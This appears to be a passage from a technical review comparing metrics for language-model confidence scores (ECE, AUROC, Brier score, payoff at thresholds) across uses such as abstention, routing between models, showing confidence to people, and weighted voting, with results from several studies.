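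A poorly calibrated method can still do well if its scores happen to fall on the right side of the threshold. If Method B used 0.76 and 0.74 instead of 0.99 and 0.95, its ECE would be 0.152, but it would still earn the maximum of 0.60. At *t* = 0.5, however, it would answer everything and earn only 0.20.

When the penalty is known, the simplest metric is therefore the average payoff. When it isn't, the Brier score is a reasonable substitute because it averages the losses over all thresholds, up to a constant factor. Multiplying the payoffs by 1 − *t* makes a correct answer earn 1 − *t* and an error lose *t*. A wrong answer with confidence *c* then loses *t* at every threshold below *c*, which averages *c*²/2 over thresholds from 0 to 1. A correct answer with confidence *c* misses out on 1 − *t* at every threshold above *c*, which averages (1 − *c*)²/2. Both averages are half the squared error.

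### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The rule can also be part of a benchmark. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Nine of the ten benchmarks it examines give no credit for abstaining. The paper proposes stating the threshold *t* and the penalty for a wrong answer, *t*/(1 − *t*), in the instructions for each question. (The preprint gives the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) One model can be best at every threshold if the instructions state the threshold, whereas if they leave it out, a model that abstains often will do better under some penalties and one that rarely abstains will do better under others.

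*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the version published in *Nature* in 2026, which uses a different scale. An abstention earns *t*, a correct answer 1 and an error 0. The new scale doesn't change the best decision or the order of the methods. At the fixed threshold of 0.75, Methods A, B and C would score 0.75, 0.60 and 0.825. In Moon's case study, four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below a system that always abstains.

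Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to penalties. When told that an error would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points, the models still answered almost everything. The researchers then decided outside the model whether to answer or abstain, by comparing its stated confidence with the threshold that the penalty implies. The table shows three of their ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, for penalties of at least 10 points. The payoffs are rescaled by the size of the penalty.

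| | ECE | Area under the accuracy-rejection curve | Payoff, model decides | Payoff, outside threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.499 | 0.533 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.474 | 0.429 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.479 | 0.178 | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The outside threshold helped all ten models, but every payoff stayed negative, so abstaining on everything would have been better. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, mainly because its average confidence was the lowest, at 0.51, so its answers rarely passed a threshold above 0.9. Gemini-3-Flash had by far the best accuracy-rejection curve, but with a fixed threshold, good ranking couldn't make up for its overconfidence. Its average confidence was 0.89, so many of its wrong answers passed the threshold.

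Moon's experiments show why a high abstention rate isn't evidence that a model follows the rule. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At *t* = 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The models also barely responded to the threshold when the prompt gave them the probability that an answer was correct, so poor confidence estimates can't be the whole explanation.

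*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that another model, Gemma 3 27B, did abstain more as the instructed threshold rose and as its confidence fell. Without an instructed threshold, it tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%. That threshold would be far too low for a penalty of 3 points.

AUROC and ECE evaluate confidence scores, but a model that decides for itself whether to answer may not use those scores. It is better to report the payoff at several thresholds and check whether the model ever answers a question at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one.

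### Tuning the threshold to a target error rate

Many applications have a target such as "no more than 5% of the answers given may be wrong". The usual procedure is to take a set of labelled answers and choose the confidence threshold that gives the highest coverage within the target. The result depends heavily on the order of the most confident answers, and not on calibration.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) focuses on semantic entropy and tests this procedure on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of general and medical questions. On TriviaQA, many of Qwen3-4B's answers had an entropy of zero because all the samples agreed, but some of those answers were wrong. These answers are tied, so if 10% of them were wrong, for example, the system couldn't reach a 5% error rate without abstaining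 on everything.

To separate such answers, Phillips and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict correctness from the model's internal activations, and combined its output with the entropy. They measured **target calibration error (TCE)**, the average gap between the target error rate and the actual one on test questions, for targets from 5% to 30%. These are some of the results for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions:

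| | AUROC (higher is better) | E-AURC (lower is better) | TCE (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.811 | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Probe | 0.759 | 0.146 | 0.073 |
| Both combined | 0.791 | 0.114 | 0.061 |

Semantic entropy has the best AUROC, but the combination does better on the two metrics more closely related to selective prediction. The differences are small for a test set of 150 questions.

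The study's evidence against relying on AUROC is stronger than its evidence for the combined score. Adding the probe to semantic entropy improved E-AURC in seven of the 12 model-dataset pairs and TCE in only five. Better ranking also doesn't guarantee that a threshold will meet its target. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, adding the probe raised AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 and halved E-AURC, but worsened TCE from 0.045 to 0.077.

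One reason is that low error rates are hard to measure. Phillips and colleagues chose each threshold using about 150 answers. If 60 of those answers pass the threshold and three of the 60 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%.

TCE needs to be read with coverage, because a system can hit every target error rate while answering very few questions. TCE also penalizes an error rate below the target as much as one equally far above it. When a system abstains on every question, Phillips and colleagues use the error rate the model would have if it answered them all. That is apparently why six of the seven methods have the same TCE, 0.657, for Gemma 3 4B on the hardest dataset, although their AUROCs range from 0.634 to 0.789. Listing the coverage and actual error rate for each target would avoid these problems.

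### Working within a review budget

If reviewers can check only a fixed share of the answers, the system sends them the least confident ones. Setting the confidence threshold requires the distribution of scores but no labels. A target share is also easier to hit than a target error rate. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), thresholds set on half of the test questions gave abstention rates on the other half within an average of 1.2 percentage points of the target.

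The metric to use is the selective risk at the resulting coverage. Suppose reviewers can check eight of the 20 answers in the running example. With Method B, they see all eight errors, so the remaining 12 answers are all correct. The expected error rate among the remaining 12 is 20% with Method C and 40% with Method A.

This approach naturally suits school assessment. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark pupils' short answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. The model agreed with the human grade 70.4% of the time. Their best confidence score combined several signals from the model with a measure of how consistently people had graded similar responses. When they set aside the 40% of grades with the lowest confidence, the model agreed with the human grade on about 90% of the rest.

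If teachers regraded that 40% without mistakes, the share of all grades that are wrong would fall from 29.6% to about 6%. The review would catch roughly 80% of the errors, compared with 40% for a random selection of the same size. A perfect ranking would catch them all, because there are fewer wrong grades than regraded ones.

### Routing between a cheap and a strong model

A cascade sends each question to a cheap model first and escalates it to a stronger, more expensive one if the cheap model's confidence is low. Unlike abstaining on a wrong answer, escalating one helps only if the stronger model gets the question right.

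#### When the cheap model's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the cheap and the strong model answer a given question correctly. Escalating raises the expected number of correct answers by *p*₂ − *p*₁, so if the extra call costs as much as *c* correct answers, the system should escalate when

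$$p_2-p_1>c$$

The cheap model's confidence is enough if ranking questions by *p*₁ gives the same order as ranking them by *p*₁ − *p*₂. This holds, for example, when the strong model is equally likely to be right on every question. Jitkrittum and colleagues name three situations where the cheap model's confidence alone can fail: the strong model is good at only some questions, some labels are wrong, or the questions differ from those in training.

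A common problem is that some questions are too hard for both models. Suppose there are equal numbers of three kinds of question:

| | Cheap model correct | Strong model correct | Gain from escalating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Medium | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Hard | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

A confidence score of 0.9 on easy questions, 0.5 on medium ones and 0.1 on hard ones would be perfectly calibrated for the cheap model and have an AUROC of 0.86. But if the budget allows only a third of the questions to be escalated, escalating those with the lowest scores, the hard ones, would raise overall accuracy from 50% to only 51.7%. Escalating a random third would raise it to 55.6%, and escalating the medium questions would raise it to 63.3%.

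#### Two AUROCs instead of one

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows how AUROC relates to the gain. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the accuracies of the cheap and the strong model. AUROC₁ is the usual AUROC of the cheap model's confidence. AUROC₂ uses the same scores but measures how well they separate the questions that the *strong* model gets right from those it gets wrong. Compared with escalating the same share of questions at random, and averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%, the gain in accuracy is

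$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(\text{AUROC}_1-\tfrac12\right)-a_2(1-a_2)\left(\text{AUROC}_2-\tfrac12\right)$$

In the example above, AUROC₂ is 0.90 and both terms equal 0.089, so the average gain over random escalation is zero. The score predicts difficulty well, but difficulty affects both models.

Bouchard tested this with simulated confidence scores that all had an AUROC₁ of 0.90. Some reflected only whether the current model was right, and others reflected mostly how many of the other models got the question wrong. The gains over random escalation are in percentage points:

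| | AUROC₂, own correctness | Gain | AUROC₂, shared difficulty | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.68 | 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.91 | 2.0 |
| MATH | 0.67 | 3.9 | 0.93 | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 | 3.2 | 0.79 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 | 5.3 | 0.89 | −0.1 |

Real confidence scores are still useful for routing. With nine scores on these five benchmarks, cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing a third model seldom helped. Bouchard also trained some scores to predict the difference in correctness between the two models instead of the cheap model's correctness. For scores based on the text of the question and answer, this increased the gain on four of the five benchmarks, for example from 5.3 to 7.2 points on TriviaQA.

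Calibration becomes important again when a router compares two models' confidence scores, because the difference between the scores is meaningful only if they are on the same scale. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that routing by this difference worked better after calibration on every dataset tested. However, getting both scores can require running both models, which removes the compute savings from routing. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead train a small predictor of the benefit of deferring, which needs only the output of the model that uses less compute.

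#### Costs and room for improvement

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used semantic entropy to route 250 grade-school mathematics problems between 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for detecting the small model's errors, but only 0.734 for detecting problems where escalation would help. The large model could fix only about a third of the small model's errors.

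Routing nevertheless improved accuracy. The small model was right 37.2% of the time and the large one 48.4%. Escalating 56% of the problems to the large model gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same share at random. Applying Bouchard's formula to the reported AUROCs and accuracies gives an average gain of 5.2 points over random escalation, close to the 5.3 points that the study's routing results imply.

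But the system was more expensive than always using the large model, because computing the entropy took ten samples from the small model per problem. If a small-model call costs 1 unit and a large-model call costs 12, routing costs 16.7 units per problem, compared with 12 for always using the large model. With five samples, some settings were both cheaper than the large model alone and at least as accurate.

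Pishehvar and colleagues suggest two other checks before trusting a routing result. The first is to calculate how much a perfect router would gain over always using the large model. The gain was 8.8 points on these problems but only 2.1 on a set of artificial arithmetic problems, which left little room for any confidence score to help. The second is to compare the confidence score with a simple measure of difficulty. On the arithmetic problems, semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. A rule that only counted digits and operations, without calling a model, got 0.839 and 0.830.

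Standalone accuracy isn't enough for choosing the first model, just as AUROC₁ isn't enough for choosing the score. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B made the better first stage despite weaker standalone results, because it was better at checking its own answers.

### When the questions change

A threshold that works on one set of questions can fail on another, even if the scores rank the answers equally well on both. Suppose that, as in Method C, 3/4 of the correct answers and 1/8 of the wrong ones score 0.9, and the rest score 0.3. At 60% accuracy, 90% of the answers above a threshold of 0.75 are right, and the system earns 0.30 points per question. If accuracy falls to 30% but these shares stay the same, AUROC stays at 0.8125. However, only 72% of the answers above the threshold are right, so the system loses 0.04 points per question.

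Moon found a similar failure with real data. Applying a threshold to recalibrated P(True) outside the model gave better payoffs at *t* = 0.5 than letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line, as long as the recalibration labels came from the evaluation questions. When the labels came from TriviaQA and the questions from PopQA, another factual question set, the outside threshold did worse at *t* = 0.75 than the models' own decisions.

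The opposite failure is a system that makes no errors because it has stopped answering, which makes it useless. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) chose thresholds with a statistical method meant to keep the error rate below a limit, then applied them to new datasets. For Qwen and Gemma models, a threshold chosen on one set of multiple-choice questions let through no answers on another. Moving a threshold between two sets of open-ended factual questions also gave zero coverage.

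Averages can hide such failures. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested thresholds with a 10% limit on the error rate, using three runs in each of nine changed settings. The abstention rules in its main comparison had average error rates of about 5% to 6%, but each rule exceeded the limit in three to six of the 27 tests. Someone who has to meet the limit in every setting needs to see the worst results as well as the average.

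Some thresholds do carry over. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds chosen on one benchmark of long factual texts kept error rates broadly on target on another, though the trade-off between errors and coverage was worse. It is hard to know in advance whether a threshold will carry over, so a system that moves to new questions needs some labelled answers from them. Until those are available, a drop in coverage can serve as an early warning. In the example where accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, the share of questions answered would also have fallen, from 50% to 31%.

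## Choosing a metric for confidence shown to people and for choosing among answers

Calibration matters whenever people or software use the confidence score itself. A tuned threshold makes up for Method B's bad scale, but a person who sees "95%" next to an answer has no such correction. Method B gives 0.95 to eight answers that are all wrong, so a reader who takes the number at face value would accept all eight.

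### Estimating the number of errors

Suppose a model has labelled a batch of documents and someone wants to estimate how many labels are wrong. Adding up 1 − *c* over all the confidence scores *c* gives the expected number of errors. The table shows this sum for all 20 answers in the running example, for the ten that Method C scores at 0.9, and for the ten it scores at 0.3.

| Predicted errors | All 20 answers | C's top ten | C's bottom ten |
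| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Method B | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Method C | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Actual errors | 8 | 1 | 7 |

A and C predict the right total number of errors, while B's total leaves out nearly all of them. The predicted total can't be off by more than the ECE times the number of answers. For B, this limit is 0.374 × 20 = 7.48, which is exactly how far its total falls short.

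A low ECE therefore guarantees a good estimate of the total, but the estimate can also be good when ECE is high, because it only requires average confidence to equal accuracy. If Method C's two scores were swapped, it would still predict 8 errors, even though its ECE would be 0.6. The most direct metric for this use is average confidence minus accuracy, whose sign shows whether the estimate will be too low or too high.

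Method A gives every answer the same score, so it doesn't help people judge a single answer. It predicts four errors in any group of ten, whether the group contains one or seven. Good discrimination also makes estimates of the total number of errors in new answers more precise. If both methods stay calibrated and errors are independent, the standard deviation of the number of errors in 20 answers, given the scores, is √(20 × 0.24) ≈ 2.2 for A and √(10 × 0.09 + 10 × 0.21) ≈ 1.7 for C.

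### How people respond to miscalibrated confidence

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photos. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant's group.

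| Average displayed confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's confidence was ten points too high or too low, participants lost close to half of the benefit. Only 26% of those who saw the overconfident AI and 29% of those who saw the underconfident AI described its confidence correctly.

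In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on practice questions. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but they also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more good advice, so their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

People can learn to correct for miscalibrated confidence under favourable conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants judge whether an AI was right from its confidence alone. Each participant made 50 judgements and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. In three groups, the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, but it was reasonably well calibrated in one group, too high in another and too low in the third. With the overconfident AI, participants improved from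 55% correct in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same final accuracy as in the other two groups.

Li and Steyvers fitted this learning with a model that has the same form as Platt scaling. It gives each participant an intercept for baseline trust and a slope for sensitivity to confidence, and adjusts both after every round. Participants found it hard to reverse the slope. In a fourth group, where low confidence meant the AI was probably right, 44% had not learned this by the end.

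Most users of language models don't get this kind of practice, because they rarely find out right away whether an answer was right. Even feedback protects them only partly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback relied less on a consistently unhelpful model, but it still persuaded them 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer.

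Calling a miscalibrated score something other than confidence is unlikely, on its own, to make it safe to show. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), participants saw scores for the quality of a model's explanations. They relied on the same numbers to nearly the same extent whether the screen called them "AI confidence" or named a specific quality, such as visual fidelity. The study didn't test an explicit warning that the number isn't a probability.

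### When a less accurate adviser helps more

Once confidence scores are calibrated, discrimination determines how much they help people. Li and Steyvers (2025) measured this in *Beyond Accuracy* with 110 participants, who watched moving dots for three seconds and chose the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, could revise their choice, and learned the correct colour. Each participant completed 100 trials with one of five simulated assistants.

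| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The last assistant was right less often than the first three, but people did significantly better with it than with any of them.

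The "ideal user" column comes from applying the study's formula to someone who is right 55% of the time alone and always equally sure. Such a person should follow the AI when its chance of being right, given its confidence, exceeds their own. If the person's accuracy is *h* and the AI's is *a*, the combined accuracy is

$$h\bigl[a\,\Phi(r)+(1-a)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr]+a\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr],\qquad r=\frac{\operatorname{logit}(h)-\operatorname{logit}(a)}{d}-\frac d2$$

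Here *d* = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) is the distance between the AI's confidence on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, and logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The first term covers the questions where the person relies on their own answer, and the second covers the AI's correct answers that the person accepts.

The two extremes show why ranking can outweigh accuracy. If the AI's confidence is uninformative, the best strategy is to always follow whoever is more accurate, which gives 0.66 here. If its ranking is perfect, the person accepts all its correct answers and handles the rest alone. Their combined accuracy is then *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's, or 0.80 when both are 0.55. An adviser with 55% accuracy and perfect ranking beats one with 66% accuracy and uninformative confidence whenever the person's own accuracy is above (0.66 − 0.55)/0.45 ≈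 0.24. Below that, the person does better by always following the more accurate adviser.

The formula assumes that people are just as accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong as on the others. If people and the AI struggle with the same questions, knowing that the AI is unsure helps less, just as routing to a stronger model helps less when that model fails on the same hard questions. Participants also saw the correct answer after every round of the experiment, so they could learn how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. The experiment therefore does not show how much discrimination helps someone reading a percentage for the first time.

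*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, mostly tests the effect of discrimination, although it appears to show a large effect of calibration. In the experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with suggestions from a simulated AI, each labeled with high, medium or low confidence. The advice raised accuracy by 20 points when confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points when it was "miscalibrated". "Calibrated" meant that every correct suggestion came with high confidence and every wrong one with low confidence, which is a perfect ranking. The "miscalibrated" cases reversed that ranking. A score calibrated in the usual sense would sometimes show high confidence in a wrong answer.

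#### Measuring the reader's confidence

Many chatbots don't show a confidence score, so readers have to judge confidence from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 participants read a model's answers with explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared the calibration and discrimination of these estimates with those of the model's internal confidence.

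People overestimated the models' accuracy, and they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own confidence scores did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanation opened with wording that matched the model's confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and came closer to the scores in separating right answers from wrong ones.

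This suggests that a better way to test any display of confidence is to calculate ECE and AUROC from the probability readers assign to each answer being correct. A well-calibrated internal score is little use if the interface doesn't convey it. If readers also make a decision, the most direct measure is their final accuracy compared with their accuracy without the display.

### Voting among several answers

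A different use of confidence is to choose among several answers to the same question. The usual method, self-consistency, samples a number of answers and picks the most frequent one. Confidence-weighted voting gives more weight to answers that the model is more confident about. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give answer *a* a total weight of

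$$\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(c_j/T)}$$

where *cᵢ* is the confidence in sample *i* and *T* is a temperature. A high temperature makes all votes nearly equal, and a temperature close to zero lets the most confident sample decide alone.

For example, suppose three samples give answer X with a confidence of 0.93 and two give answer Y with a confidence of 0.98. At *T* = 1, a vote for Y counts 1.05 times as much as a vote for X, so X wins. At *T* = 0.1, it counts exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 times as much, so Y wins by 3.3 to 3. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because the temperature can be tuned on labelled questions.

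Taubenfeld and colleagues tested confidence-weighted voting with nine open models on four sets of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. An unweighted vote needed 18.6 samples on average to match a ten-sample vote weighted by P(True), so weighting reduced the number of samples needed by 46%.

| | Samples saved | Within-question discrimination (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
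| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 |
| Response probability | 31% | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 10% | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 |

The method with the lowest ECE saved the fewest samples, and the method with the best Brier score wasn't the best either. Both metrics were computed after temperature scaling, so poorly scaled confidence values aren't the main explanation. The accuracy gains were modest. With ten samples each, weighting votes by P(True) improved accuracy over the ordinary vote by a relative 1.1%.

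#### Within-question discrimination

A vote compares only answers to the same question, but ECE, the Brier score and ordinary AUROC pool answers to different questions. **Within-question discrimination** suits voting better because it measures how often the correct answer has the higher confidence, across all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to the same question.

Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. A confidence method gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. Its ECE is zero. If the two kinds are equally common, 95% of the correct answers have the high score and 95% of the wrong ones have the low score, so the pooled AUROC is

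$$0.95\times0.95+\tfrac12\,(0.95\times0.05+0.05\times0.95)=0.95$$

When all answers to a question have the same confidence score, weighting votes by that score doesn't change which answer wins. If ties count as half, within-question discrimination is 0.5.

A method can also be excellent for choosing among answers but terrible for deciding when to withhold an answer. Suppose a method gives 0.2 to correct and 0.1 to wrong answers on easy questions, and 0.9 to correct and 0.8 to wrong answers on hard ones. It always ranks the correct answer higher within a question. But most correct answers score 0.2 and most wrong ones 0.8, so the pooled AUROC is 0.10 and the ECE is 0.765.

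In the study's table, within-question discrimination ranks the four methods in the same order as the savings. This is weak evidence that the metric predicts savings precisely, because there are only four methods and two of them saved almost the same amount. It is also unclear how the metric treats ties. The published formula gives no credit for a tie, but a method that scores answers only 0 or 1 produces so many ties that its 52.2% on this metric would be surprisingly high without some adjustment.

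The metric also ignores how far apart scores are, which affects a weighted vote. With stated confidence from 0 to 100, a weighted vote of ten samples was 1.4% less accurate than an ordinary vote at *T* = 1, but 0.4% more accurate after *T* was tuned. Tuning didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence. At *T* = 1, a ten-point lead multiplies a vote's weight by about 22,000, so the most confident samples probably outweighed the rest.

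Choosing the single most confident answer did even worse. With P(True) and ten samples, it was 4.5% less accurate than the ordinary vote. A score that picks the correct answer in 62% of pairs adds useful information to the vote count but can't replace it. The final comparison should therefore measure accuracy at a fixed number of samples, with the temperature tuned on separate questions.

#### Checking whether an answer reappears

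*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) proposes a confidence signal for voting. The method cuts off a model's written reasoning after 75% of its length, lets the model write a new ending, and gives the answer more weight if the new ending reaches it again.

Iwase and colleagues calculate AUROC for each problem and then average, leaving out problems where the first samples were all right or all wrong. Their average weights problems equally, which differs slightly from within-question discrimination, where every pair of a correct and a wrong answer counts equally. With 30 samples, a problem with 15 correct and 15 wrong answers supplies 225 pairs, but one with a single wrong answer supplies only 29.

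Prefix consistency had the best average in 15 of the 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four sets of mathematics and science problems. These are four of the combinations:

| AUROC averaged per problem | Prefix consistency | P(True) | Stated confidence | Self-certainty (from token probabilities) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science olympiad | 0.719 | 0.568 | 0.516 | 0.570 |
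| Nemotron3-30B, AIME 2025 | 0.682 | 0.578 | 0.606 | 0.520 |
| Nemotron2-9B, AIME 2025 | 0.631 | 0.724 | 0.584 | 0.537 |
| Ministral3-14B, AIME 2025 | 0.756 | 0.441 | 0.525 | 0.408 |

P(True) was the best choice in the earlier study, but here it ranges from clearly useful to worse than chance. Where the value is below 0.5, weighting by the score shifts the vote toward wrong answers.

A simple case with only two possible answers shows how prefix consistency can rescue a correct answer that is in the minority. Let *p* be the share of first samples that are correct, and suppose correct answers reappear at rate *r_C* and wrong ones at rate *r_W*. Answers that don't reappear add the same total weight to both sides, because each such pair contains one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer therefore wins in the long run if *p r_C* > (1 − *p*) *r_W*, which means

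$$p>\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}$$

An ordinary vote needs *p* > 1/2. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66% of its correct answers and 22% of its wrong ones, which lowers the threshold to about 0.25.

Across the 20 combinations, an ordinary vote needed a median of 4.6 times as many tokens as the weighted vote to get close to its own best accuracy, counting the tokens used for the new endings. But good discrimination doesn't always reduce token use. On AIME 2025, prefix consistency was the best signal for Nemotron3-30B, yet it needed more tokens than ordinary voting. A single sample was right 90% of the time and an ordinary vote reached 97%, so weighting could improve accuracy very little.

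### Composite scores

Some researchers combine discrimination and calibration in one number. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, a study of models that answer questions about images, use the same weights as their earlier benchmark of reasoning models:

$$0.6\cdot\text{AUROC}+0.4\cdot(1-\text{ECE})$$

Khanmohammadi and colleagues use a score that combines AUROC and ECE to decide when to stop training each of five confidence methods, and to select the settings for two of them, including their own. They give AUROC more weight because they consider ranking the main practical requirement, and they include ECE to discourage confidence scores that can't be read as probabilities.

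With these weights, reducing ECE by 0.03 counts as much as raising AUROC by 0.02, but nothing about a particular use of confidence implies that equivalence. Methods A, B and C get composite scores of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.89, which ranks them C, B, A. None of the uses considered so far gives that order. A fixed threshold of 0.75 gives C, A, B; a tuned threshold gives B, C, A; and predicting the number of errors ties A and C, with B last.

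Small changes to the weights also change the order, which is C, A, B with 40% of the weight on AUROC and B, C, A with 70%. The composite gives Method A 0.70, even though its confidence score contains no information about individual answers, because an AUROC of 0.5 still contributes 0.30.

The paper's method adds a training term that teaches a small network to give correct answers higher confidence when the image is present than when it is blacked out. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, this term raised ECE from 4.9% to 8.9%. At the composite's exchange rate, the term is worth keeping if it also raises AUROC by at least 2.7 points. A developer who will recalibrate the scores should keep it for a much smaller gain in AUROC, while one who will show users the raw scores might drop it even if the gain is larger.

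If training requires a single metric and the use is known, it is better to optimise performance on that use, such as the accuracy of the vote. If the scores will serve as probabilities in decisions where the harm from each kind of error is unknown, the Brier score is a better default than the composite, because its balance between calibration and discrimination comes from averaging the losses over all decision thresholds.
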